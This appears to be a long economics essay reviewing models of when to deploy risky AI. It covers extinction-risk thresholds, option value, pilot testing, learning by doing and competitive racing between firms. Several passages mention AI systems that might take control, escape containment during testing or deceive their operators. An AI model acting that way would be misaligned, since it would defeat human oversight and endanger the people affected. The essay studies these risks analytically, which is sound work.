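When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total extinction risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all for either value of γ, because the ratio of six is already too high.

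Jones also calculates the highest one-off risk worth taking for a permanent change, including the extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small extinction risk. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change the chance of being alive. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, justifies an extinction risk of about 25 percent by itself.

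Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than a reader might think from their headline numbers. Both find that large risks can be worth taking for much longer lives, but Bostrom assumes a far greater increase in lifespan than Jones does. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no medical revolution should accept a risk much closer to the 2 to 5 percent that Jones gives for γ of 2 or 3.

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting for the risk to fall, but his cutoffs can replace W/(W + D) in the timing rule. With a starting risk of 50 percent, λ at 20 percent and k at 2.5 percent, Bostrom's 97 percent cutoff gives a wait of 7.7 years. Jones's 29 percent gives about 14 years, and his 4.9 percent gives about 23. Jones's waits are approximate because ordinary growth would slowly change his cutoffs in the meantime. Even so, an actor that would accept a 29 percent risk in a now-or-never choice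 would wait until the risk fell to just over 3 percent if it had the option.

Later work mostly supports caution. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include growth from sources other than AI and safety progress during a pause, both of which make waiting more attractive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers how a social planner acting for humanity would respond to an AI that might take control. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if the risk couldn't be eliminated. This result is overturned only if consumption can raise wellbeing without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

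### Whose lives count?

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns the people it leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to its "single-minded focus on people alive today", which is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish the moral importance of future generations. Haggstrom also argues that the paper ignores what living people want. Most would not accept a large risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and many care about what happens after they die. Haggstrom also criticizes Bostrom for never discussing consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence.

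Bostrom had also planned to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective, counting everyone who might ever live, but he put this off to future work that he says may never get done. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a critic that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the paper offers little guidance on when anyone should launch. Haggstrom's point about preferences is harder to dismiss, because it applies even if only the living count. If they care about their descendants, they would lose more in extinction than their own remaining 40 years, so D is larger and they should wait longer.

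Counting future generations directly changes k as well. In the person-affecting model, everyone who dies during the wait misses the prize. From an impersonal perspective with no discounting, other people will be there to enjoy it, so only the chance that humanity doesn't survive the wait matters. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait in the standard example (a starting risk of 50 percent and λ at 20 percent) rises from 7.5 years to 23, and the acceptable risk falls from 11 percent to 0.5 percent. If the chance is 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 12 years. Someone who cares about the far future therefore has reason to wait longer than Bostrom's actor, but how much longer depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence.

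One of Jones's results seems to support the opposite conclusion. When he gives the future more weight and AI doesn't affect mortality, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2, and would eventually drop to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because so many future people would live longer. This follows from treating the choice as now or never. Future generations can have the longer lives whether AI arrives this decade or in twenty years. With Jones's discounting in that example and λ at 20 percent, the timing rule lowers the acceptable risk from 91 percent to about 2.4 percent, after a wait of roughly 15 years.

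People alive today also differ in how long they should want to wait. In the standard example, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about two years, and someone with sixty years left, more than nine. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off, as some moral theories recommend, would therefore shorten the wait.

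Everyone in this dispute should want safety research to go faster. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they don't care about the far future. They note that the argument from future generations would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government could not impose. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for AI. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing.

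If such spending could raise λ from 20 to 100 percent, the best wait in the standard example would fall from 7.5 years to 3 for someone who counts only the living. For someone who counts everyone and puts the background risk at 0.1 percent, the best wait would fall from 23 years to about 6.

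## When does uncertainty favour acting sooner, even without rivals?

In most of the examples so far, an actor that waits still learns something or becomes safer. The bad news principle relies on this. For example, a firm can find out next year's widget price without building the factory. But an actor can learn some facts only by investing. Nobody can find out how much oil lies under a particular field by watching the oil price.

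### Paying to find out

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, studied projects carried out in stages. Each stage costs money and reveals more about the final benefit, and the sponsor can stop after any of them. Their example of a very useful stage is a seismic test for oil, which is fairly cheap and resolves much of the uncertainty. The test may therefore be worth doing even when drilling would lose money on average.

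The AI system from the worked case shows why. At V = 25, deploying it loses 10 on average. Suppose that waiting reveals nothing about its safety, but a small pilot would. The pilot costs 2, earns nothing, and does damage of 5 if the system is unsafe, so on average it loses 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3. A year later the actor deploys only if the system has proved safe, and gains 25 − 10 = 15:

value of running the pilot = 0.8 × 15 / 1.1 − 3 = 7.9

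Deploying at once loses 10 and staying out earns nothing, so the actor should run the pilot, even though the pilot itself loses money.

More uncertainty strengthens the case for running the pilot. If the prize doubles to 50 and the catastrophic loss doubles to 200, deploying at once still loses 10 on average, but running the pilot is worth 26.1, because the actor can collect the larger prize if the results are good and avoid the larger loss if they are bad.

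Roberts and Weitzman derived a general rule for when to continue a project. They assume that the possible benefits follow a bell curv​e whose standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. If finishing the project will cost another 10 and there is no uncertainty, the sponsor should continue only if the benefit is at least 10. With a standard deviation of 10, an average benefit of 3 is enough. With a standard deviation of 20, the sponsor should continue even if the average benefit is about −10, because it will probably quit early and pay only part of the cost.

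Uncertainty may help to explain why companies' research spending follows the business cycle less closely than their other investment. In a preliminary draft of *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, Crouzet and Eberly examined American business investment since 1950. Spending on equipment and buildings had a correlation of 0.73 with the business cycle, while research spending had a correlation of only 0.45. As a share of output, research spending even rose in some recessions, including those of 2008 and 2020. Crouzet and Eberly attribute this pattern to uncertainty, which rises in recessions and gives firms a reason to postpone building a factory but also a reason to continue research that will resolve the uncertainty. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because recessions change much else besides uncertainty, and other economists have explained the same pattern by the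 costs of adjusting research budgets.

A pilot is worth running only if it is much less dangerous than the full deployment. Suppose that, instead of doing damage of 5, a pilot of an unsafe system might cause the entire catastrophe. The pilot is then worth running only if the chance of this is below about 45 percent with D = 100, or below 4.5 percent with D = 1,000. A drug company can usually limit a trial to a few hundred patients, but a developer testing whether an AI system would escape its control has to be confident that the test can contain it.

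### Projects that take years to build

The economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in *Investment Lags* (1996) that uncertainty can also hasten an investment that takes a long time to complete. Their result depends on what a firm loses by starting a year later.

When a project takes years to build, more uncertainty can raise the cost of delay, because the owner keeps the gains and can avoid the running losses. Suppose a data centre costs 100 a year to run. If the owner could build it overnight, a year's delay would cost it this year's profit, which it can estimate from today's prices. If construction takes four years, the delay costs it the profit of a year that is still far off. If revenue in that year is equally likely to be 80 or 120, the owner expects a profit of 10, because it can leave the building idle in the bad case. If revenue is equally likely to be 40 or 160, the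 owner expects a profit of 30, so the delay costs three times as much.

Uncertainty still raises the value of waiting for news, so the two effects compete. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, which reworks Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, finds the usual result when construction time is short: more uncertainty raises the profit at which a firm will invest. When construction time is long enough, more uncertainty first raises that profit level and then lowers it. The longer the construction time, the wider the range in which uncertainty speeds up investment. In a special case of *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, with a long enough lag and no discounting, the two effects cancel exactly, and a firm should build at the same time and on the same scale as if it knew the future.

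This is a plausible reason to order chips and start data centres early when demand for AI is hard to predict, since the owner can switch off a data centre that turns out to be unprofitable. But it is a poor reason to deploy a dangerous system early, because an actor that has caused a catastrophe can't escape the loss by abandoning the project.

### When delay can't be undone either

Waiting may also cause a permanent loss. If a government makes power companies install filters, the money can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but a government that waits may find that the pollution is harmful and will stay in the air for a century. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between these two mistakes. The first is a reason to spend less on pollution control today, and the second is a reason to pollute less.

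In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes the avoided damage as a "sunk benefit" of acting now. He notes that in Kolstad's earlier model, faster learning leads to lower emissions today if controlling pollution has no sunk cost. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning could either raise or lower emissions today.

Pindyck's own model treats the environmental policy as the investment. The harm done by each unit of pollution follows a random walk, and the government can pay a sunk cost to end emissions permanently. The multiple is the same as in the firm's investment threshold, so with the figures that made it 2 for the firm, the government should wait until the harm is twice the level at which the policy would break even. In the simplest version of the model, the threshold for a pollutant that never clears is half that for one that clears at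 4 percent a year, but the multiple is 2 in both cases. More uncertainty delays the policy, so more pollution is emitted before it is adopted.

The same mathematics could support opposite policies on AI, because uncertainty is a reason to delay whichever step is irreversible. That step could be deploying the technology, or it could be restricting it, for example through a ban that would be hard to repeal or would break up research teams for good. Anyone arguing from option value has to show which of the two would be harder to reverse and how bad each mistake would be.

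Outside dangers can also make waiting irreversible. In the example with a year of testing and V = 50, waiting was worth 29.1 and investing at once was worth 10. Suppose that some other disaster might strike by the end of that year, cause the actor a loss of 100 and end the project, and that deploying at once would prevent it. Waiting is then better only if the chance of that disaster is below about 16 percent. A 16 percent risk would be high for a single year, so a perfect safety test would usually be worth the wait, although a test that revealed little would not be.

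### Does expecting an answer make people careful?

If news about a risk will arrive for free and nothing terrible will happen in the meantime, a person might take more risk until then, although taking less seems natural. For example, someone who expects doctors to discover soon which foods are harmful might eat more freely today, because they can cut back later if they need to.

The economist Larry Epstein found a condition in 1980 that separates these cases. Let J(c, p) be the best future an actor can expect after consuming an amount c today and later holding beliefs p about the danger. The slope ∂J/∂c measures how one more unit of consumption today changes that future. Better information always reduces consumption today if the slope is a concave (downward-curving) function of the beliefs, and always increases it if the slope is convex. Better information makes some possible later beliefs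 more alarming and others more reassuring without changing their average, and this spread lowers the average value of a concave slope.

Epstein's condition is hard to apply because the slope depends on what the actor will do later. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, turned it into a condition on the actor's preferences. They consider a product that may prove toxic. People consume c₁ today and c₂ later, and a fraction s of today's amount remains in their bodies or the environment. Later wellbeing is v(z), where

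z = c₂ − x(sc₁ + c₂)

and x is the unknown harm per unit. Scientists will learn more about x before people choose c₂.

Better science has two effects on today's choice. People will be able to choose c₂ more wisely, which makes them better off in the future and less worried about it now. But their later exposure will also vary more, since they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news. A prudent person prepares for a more variable future by being careful today. Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect wins when

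−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

The left side is prudence, which measures how strongly people save in response to an uncertain future. The expression in brackets on the right is risk aversion, or how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence must be more than twice as large as risk aversion.

For the most common utility function in economics, the answer depends only on γ, the curvature that Jones used to calculate acceptable extinction risks. Risk aversion is γ/z and prudence is (γ + 1)/z, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1:

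| γ | Prudence × z | Twice risk aversion × z | Effect of better information on risk-taking today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | less |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | more |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | more |

When γ is 2 or 3, the values that made Jones's society so cautious about extinction, expecting better science is therefore a reason to take more risk now. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ from real behaviour range from 0.1 to 100, so the data don't settle the matter. They suggest that γ = 1 may explain why several well-known climate models, which used that value, found that learning made little difference to the best policy.

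Irreversibility favours caution. In one of their simulations, where γ is 0.5, consumption today falls from 10 to 4 when scientists go from learning nothing to being able to say with 70 percent confidence which of two levels of harm is correct. If people also can't remove any of the product that has already built up, it falls to less than 2. When γ is 2, the two effects work in opposite directions, so more information sometimes lowers consumption and sometimes raises it. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to preserve more flexibility under more uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" once such effects are included.

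The condition is exact only for certain families of utility functions, for small risks, or when the harm can take just two values. It also assumes that people can take a little more or less of the product and adjust the dose later. Deciding how many AI systems to deploy is somewhat like this, but deploying a system that could destroy everything is not, because nobody could adjust the dose afterwards if it did. For a single all-or-nothing decision like that, the simple comparison between 29.1 and 10 is a better guide.

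### Why fear of extinction may weaken prevention

Another reason to act early is that humanity may not survive until later. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, ask how learning about extinction risk should change people's patience. A selfish person treats extinction like any other way of dying. Someone who cares equally about their descendants is less troubled by their own death, because their children will still enjoy the future, but extinction would take that future from their descendants too.

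In a population of constant size, the altruist in this model values each year at 1 − M times the year before, where M is the yearly chance of extinction. A benefit of 100 in thirty years is therefore worth 97 today if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, but 55 if it is 2 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who start to take extinction seriously may become less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. They make an exception for measures that people believe will succeed.

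Some arithmetic shows how much that exception matters. With a constant yearly risk M, humanity can expect to last about 1/M years. If AI adds 1 percent a year to a 1 percent risk from everything else, humanity can expect to last 50 years, and removing the AI risk would add 50 more. If AI instead adds 9 percent, humanity can expect to last only 10 years. Cutting the AI risk from 9 to 8 percent would then add about one year, but removing it altogether would add 90. A higher risk therefore makes a small improvement less valuable and a complete solution more valuable. The same is true of a danger that will soon pass, since surviving it brings a long future.

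This is why the social planner in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, can still be willing to pay so much, since the payment in that model removes the risk. Even when the extinction risk is capped at a level that looks almost negligible, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it.

It is unclear how much the paradox affects real people. Growiec and Prettner offer a theory but no evidence that anyone has become less patient after hearing about extinction risk. They cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by an average of 33 percent a year. Another percentage point or two would hardly change the decisions of people that impatient, but it would matter more to a patient planner. In the standard example from the previous section, an extra 2.5 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes would double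 the cost of delay k, shorten the best wait from 7.5 years to 4.6, and raise the acceptable launch risk from 11 to 20 percent.

### Two models of adopting AI

Economists have used these ideas to ask how quickly society should adopt AI, and have reached different answers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back.

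As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. In the main example, the probability of a disaster is initially 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the probability has dropped to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. A sector should adopt AI when the extra output it would gain now outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors go first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows.

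In the example, disaster damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have adopted AI can't go back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises annual growth from 2 percent to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Better technology slows adoption because the possible damage grows with its abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more important, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the damages are smaller than the output AI produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

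Joshua Gans, a different author from Gan, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about learning. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) finds that society generally has a reason to adopt AI faster if it can discover harms only by using AI. In his model, society chooses how much AI to use in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding this out during the first period equals the share of possible uses in which society has adopted it.

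The two models differ in their assumption about how fast news of the danger arrives. For Acemoglu and Lensman, the rate is the same whether every sector uses AI or none does, while for Gans it rises as people use AI more widely. Gans calls the first case "lab learning" and the second learning by doing.

A numerical version of Gans's model shows the consequences. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. A benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 as much as one in the first. A laboratory, where there is one, has a 50 percent chance of detecting a harmful technology before the second period. Without any learning, society should adopt AI if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. The best level of adoption in the first period is then:

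| How society learns | Can it reverse adoption? | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 69% | 42% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

With a 28 percent chance of harm, using AI in the first period loses 0.12 on average. If adoption is reversible, the loss is worth accepting because society will know for certain by the second period whether to continue, and that knowledge is worth 0.65. Early use remains worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches 39 percent. (The 2024 draft of the paper gives a higher cutoff because of a sign error, but its payoffs imply 39 percent.) If adoption is irreversible, a pessimistic society should still use some AI to learn whether it is harmful, while an optimistic one should hold some back.

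Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to delay also depends on adoption being irreversible. In their model, if every sector could switch back after a disaster, each should adopt AI as soon as it produced more than the old technology. The advice depends as well on news about the risk arriving without adoption. They defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it becomes widespread, and they leave deliberate experiments to future research.

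Each assumption suits some harms better than others. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in use as in the test, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when the harm depends on how millions of people respond, for example to a new social media algorithm. Using AI more widely may be the only way to learn about those harms. Laboratory tests could more plausibly reveal that a model can design a weapon or would deceive its operators.

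Developers can learn something about a system's safety before releasing it fully. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) assumes that deployment shows whether a system is safe, while beta testing gives only an imperfect signal. The better the test, the less a company gains from deploying early to find out. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted experiment, then use the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

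Gans's case for learning by doing is weakest for catastrophic risks. His model assumes that using a tenth as much AI does a tenth as much damage, so a small early trial does little harm. He considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and leaves existential risk aside. If a single copy of a system could cause the whole catastrophe, limited use would offer much less protection, and the first clear evidence of danger might be the catastrophe itself. A company worried about ordinary product failures can instead wait and learn from the mistakes of a competitor that deploys first.

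## How do rivals time the investment when each bears only its own losses?

A company that lets a competitor go first may have nothing left to win if the competitor succeeds. In the example with a year of testing and V = 50, waiting was worth 29.1 because no rival could deploy in the meantime. If a rival has a probability q of taking the whole prize during that year, waiting is worth 29.1(1 − q), since losses are private and a rival that fails bears its loss alone. Waiting is still worth more than the 10 from investing now when q is below about 66 percent. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, investing now loses money on average, so no value of q would justify it.

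A fixed q makes early investment more attractive, but *Strategic investment under uncertainty* points out that it doesn't explain what the rival does. The rival faces the same choice and tries to guess the first actor's plans, so q depends on what both decide.

Consider two identical actors, each with a one-in-five chance that its system is unsafe, and suppose that one system's safety reveals nothing about the other's. The first to succeed takes the whole prize, and they split it if they succeed at the same time. Each pays its own sunk cost of 10 and bears its own loss of 100. One actor's expected profit is then:

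| Prize (V) | Both wait | It deploys, rival waits | It waits, rival deploys | Both deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.5 | 10 | 5.8 | −6 |
| 100 | 36.4 | 50 | 13.1 | 18 |

With a prize of 50, each actor does better by waiting, whatever the other does. With a prize of 100, each does better by deploying, so both deploy and each expects to gain 18, about half what it would expect if both waited. A lone actor with a prize of 100 would wait, because waiting would be worth 65.5 and deploying only 50.

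A lone actor would need a prize of 312.5 before it deployed without testing. With two rivals, one will deploy once the prize passes 62.5, and both will once it passes about 85. Competition removes most of the extra return a lone actor would demand, but the prize must still be well above the break-even value of 37.5.

### Why the first move creeps earlier

The rivals in this example have only two dates to choose from. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that can adopt a technology at any time. The technology gets cheaper every year, and nothing about it is uncertain.

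Suppose each of two firms earns 4 a year before either adopts. If only one has adopted, it earns 10 and its rival earns 2, and once both have adopted, each earns 5. Adoption costs 100 today, the cost falls at a rate of 10 percent a year, and the interest rate is also 10 percent. If the firms could commit to adoption dates in advance, as in an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, one would adopt after 12 years and the other after 19. The first firm's profits would be worth 41.5 today and the second firm's 36.3.

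Without such a commitment, the firms would not keep to the plan, as Hoppe (2002) explains in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*. The firm due to go second would rather adopt just before its rival, and the rival would respond by moving a little earlier still. This continues until the first adoption happens after only 4.3 years, when the technology costs 65 instead of 30. At that date, going first and going second are both worth 29.3, so neither firm wants to move any earlier. Both are worse off than if the technology had never existed, because each would then have earned 4 a year forever, which is worth 40.

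The threat of preemption therefore destroys the advantage that the firms were competing for. Fudenberg and Tirole show that it equalizes payoffs between two firms, but not in general among more than two. According to Hoppe, Kenneth Hendricks found in 1992 that firms adopt later, and keep some of the first mover's advantage, if they are unsure whether their rival can innovate.

The two firms could do much better if both waited until the technology was cheap. Adopting together after 30 years would be worth 40.3 to each of them. But a firm could get 41.5 by adopting first, after 12 years, so an agreement to wait wouldn't hold. If a sole adopter earned 8 a year instead of 10, adopting first would be worth at most 39.5, and late joint adoption would be an equilibrium. This is Fudenberg and Tirole's other main result, that rivals can wait together if the gain from preemption is small enough.

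A race would still be possible in that case, with the first adoption after 8 years and a payoff of 33.3 for each firm. Fudenberg and Tirole expect firms to settle on an equilibrium that is better for all of them. That seems reasonable for two companies that know each other's costs and profits, but a firm that isn't sure its rival will wait has a good reason to adopt early.

### How much of the option survives

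Fudenberg and Tirole left out uncertainty, the reason a lone actor demands more than the break-even value. Grenadier (2002) studied firms that face both uncertainty and competition, and found that competition greatly reduces the value of the option to wait, so firms invest when their expected profit is barely above zero. In the worked case, with a volatility of 20 percent and a δ of 4 percent, this would lower the threshold from 75 to just above 37.5.

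One can check this for two actors competing to deploy an AI system. Suppose that the first to deploy takes the whole prize if its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the first actor bears the loss, and the second is left alone with its option to invest, which is worth 0.00533V² at these values. The preemption threshold is the V at which going first becomes as good as letting the rival go first:

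0.8V − 30 = 0.2 × 0.00533V²

The left side is the expected profit from deploying, and the right side is a one-in-five chance of having no competitor. The two sides are equal at V = 39.6. If the systems were so similar that either both were safe or both unsafe, the second actor would gain nothing from the first one's failure, and the threshold would be exactly 37.5.

When catastrophes are private, the threshold can't fall any lower as long as an actor that stands aside loses nothing, because the actor would rather do that than deploy at an expected loss. However, a rival's success can hurt an actor even when the rival's failure doesn't. Suppose that the loser of the race also loses existing business worth 10. With two identical systems, the threshold then falls to 27.5, where an actor expects to lose 8 whether it deploys or lets its rival go first.

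The size of the first mover's advantage also affects how early a system comes out. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, adapts Fudenberg and Tirole's model to AI systems that improve the longer a company works on them. If a system's remaining flaws shrink at a rate of 50 percent a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, then by Qi's formulas a company without rivals would release after 3.6 years. If the first company to release gets 60 percent of the market, it will release after 1.1 years, and if it gets 80 percent, after only four months. The equation for these early dates assumes that the second company waits the full 3.6 years, although Qi describes both as releasing early. The model therefore gives a reason to expect one company to release hastily, but not necessarily both.

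### When rivals hold back together

Uncertainty can also make rivals wait longer than a lone firm would. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms competing for the same patent, whose value follows a random walk. After paying a sunk cost to begin research, a firm has a constant chance per year of making the breakthrough, and the first firm to make it gets the patent's full value.

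In this model, starting first doesn't guarantee winning, and it gives the rival a reason to hurry because the first firm could now win the patent at any time. A firm that foresees this reaction may prefer not to start the race. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack for most of the way until one sprints for the finish.

The outcome depends on how long research takes. The table applies Weeds's formulas to a project with a sunk cost of 10, a volatility of 40 percent, an interest rate of 4 percent and no trend in the patent's value. It shows how valuable the patent must be before research begins:

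| Average time to a breakthrough for one firm | Lone firm | Two rivals | Two firms that cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 75 | both at 112 | 82, then 157 |
| 2.5 years | 41 | 12, then 32 | 41, then 353 |

When research is slow, the rivals wait until the patent is worth 112. A lone firm would start at 75, and two cooperating firms would start one project at 82 and keep the other in reserve. The rivals both start at the same time, so a long quiet period ends in a burst of research. When research is fast, the first firm starts at 12, barely above its break-even value of 11.

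Joint delay is one possible equilibrium in the first row, but each firm might instead start early only because it fears that the other is about to, which Weeds calls "attack as a means of defence". Both would then do worse than if they had waited. Weeds finds that joint delay becomes more likely when volatility or the interest rate is higher, or when breakthroughs take longer. Volatility can also help in *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, where two firms can invest several times in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both to invest together at the date that is best for society.

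These results show that competition does not always destroy the option to wait, but they apply better to the start of a long research programme than to the deployment of a finished system. An actor that deploys a working AGI may win immediately, which resembles the extreme case in Weeds's model where the breakthrough follows the investment almost at once. In that case, the first firm invests at break-even and the option to wait is worth nothing. Companies that expect to reach AGI within a few years are much closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

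### Letting the rival find out

An actor may also hold back because it wants its rival to go first. In one of Hoppe's models, the first firm to adopt a new technology reveals to everyone whether it works. If the technology is likely enough to work, the firms race as they do in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. If it is less likely, each prefers to let the other take the risk. A small fall in the chance of success can therefore make both firms better off by stopping them from racing.

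The second firm to enter may also have lower costs. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, find that this advantage delays entry considerably. Under some conditions, each firm enters only with a certain probability, so its rival can't count on it to go first. Stronger demand doesn't always make entry more likely, since it can also make entering second more attractive.

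Choi and colleagues model AI deployment when firms have an incentive both to go first and to learn from a rival. Their model has two firms and two periods. Deploying a system in the first period reveals whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system before the second period. A firm that waits relies on a private test, which always passes a safe system but may also pass an unsafe one.

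If one firm deploys a safe system early and the other joins in the second period, the first keeps more than half the market. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage: early users provide data for improving the system, a better model can help build the next one, and customers find it costly to switch. They also assume the two systems' dangers may be correlated, because developers build many AI products on the same few underlying models.

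Suppose that a safe system earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and that an unsafe one costs the firm 100. If both firms are in the market, each gets half of the profit or pays half of the cost. Suppose also that the systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The table shows one firm's expected profit over the two periods in three cases:

| Case | Both wait | It deploys, rival waits | It waits, rival deploys | Both deploy |
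|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 55% risk, perfect test, first mover keeps 75% | 22.5 | 23.8 | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| B: 55% risk, perfect test, first mover keeps 70% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| C: 65% risk, test catches 70% of unsafe systems, first mover keeps 75% | 0.9 | −3.8 | 8.8 | 2.5 |

In case A, the firms learn nothing by deploying that they wouldn't have learned from the test, and they lose money on average in the first period. But each does better by deploying early, whatever the other does, because this gives it a larger share of the market later. Both therefore deploy, and each expects to earn 17.5 instead of 22.5, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

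In case B, the first mover's advantage is slightly smaller, and a firm prefers to wait if its rival waits. But if it expects the rival to deploy, it will deploy too, because waiting would earn it only 13.5. Waiting and racing are both equilibria, and fear of missing out can push the firms into racing, the worse of the two. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, used the phrase "fear of missing out" in 2023 to describe the rush into generative AI.

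In case C, the test is weaker, so trying the system on the market would provide useful information. The two firms together would earn 5 if at least one of them deployed early, compared with less than 2 if neither did. But the firm that went first would lose 3.8, while its rival would watch without deploying and gain 8.8. Neither firm deploys early, because each waits for the other to go first.

### From racing to waiting as the risk rises

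The outcome changes in a regular order as the systems become more dangerous. With the same profits and costs, and a first mover that keeps 75 percent of the market, Choi and colleagues' results imply these ranges:

| Chance that a system is unsafe | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| 50 to 60% | Both firms deploy too early |
| 60 to 73% | Too few firms deploy early |
| Above 73% | None, because firms would not deploy early even if they cooperated |

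Below 50 percent, early deployment is profitable even in the first period, and both firms deploy immediately whether or not they cooperate. "Too early" and "too few" are judged by the firms' joint profit, not by the good of society.

Each problem can arise within its range, but only for some tests and some degrees of correlation. In case C, for example, it arises only if the test catches between about 68 and 73 percent of unsafe systems. The ranges also assume that the firms choose the better equilibrium when there are two. If they don't, a race driven by fear of missing out can happen in the second range as well.

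Setting a firm's cost in a disaster equal to only one period's profit produces a risk above 50 percent, which may seem too high to be relevant. If the cost were nine times as large, with a perfect test, perfectly correlated risks and the same 75 percent share, each firm would deploy early at risks between 10 and about 12 percent, whatever its rival did.

Correlation between the firms' risks makes a race more likely when the test is good. A firm benefits from going first only if its rival's system also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there is no competitor to keep out. In case A, the chance that both systems are safe is 45 percent when the risks are perfectly correlated and about 20 percent when they are independent. The expected gain from going first is therefore 11.3 with perfect correlation, which exceeds the first-period loss of 10, but only 5.1 with independent risks. When the test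 is poor, correlation instead gives each firm more reason to wait, because it makes the rival's experiment more informative.

Even without correlation, a firm may want its rival to go first. If the rival's system is likely to fail and there is little advantage in being early, the firm can wait for the rival to withdraw and then have the market to itself.

Better tests don't always lead firms to wait. If the first mover keeps 75 percent of the market and the risk is between 50 and 53 percent, both firms deploy early even when waiting would give them a perfect test. Improving the test makes it more valuable for both to wait, but neither firm can get that value by waiting alone. When Choi and colleagues allow price competition to reduce profits a little, firms race under a wider range of conditions in the cases where racing was already the main problem.

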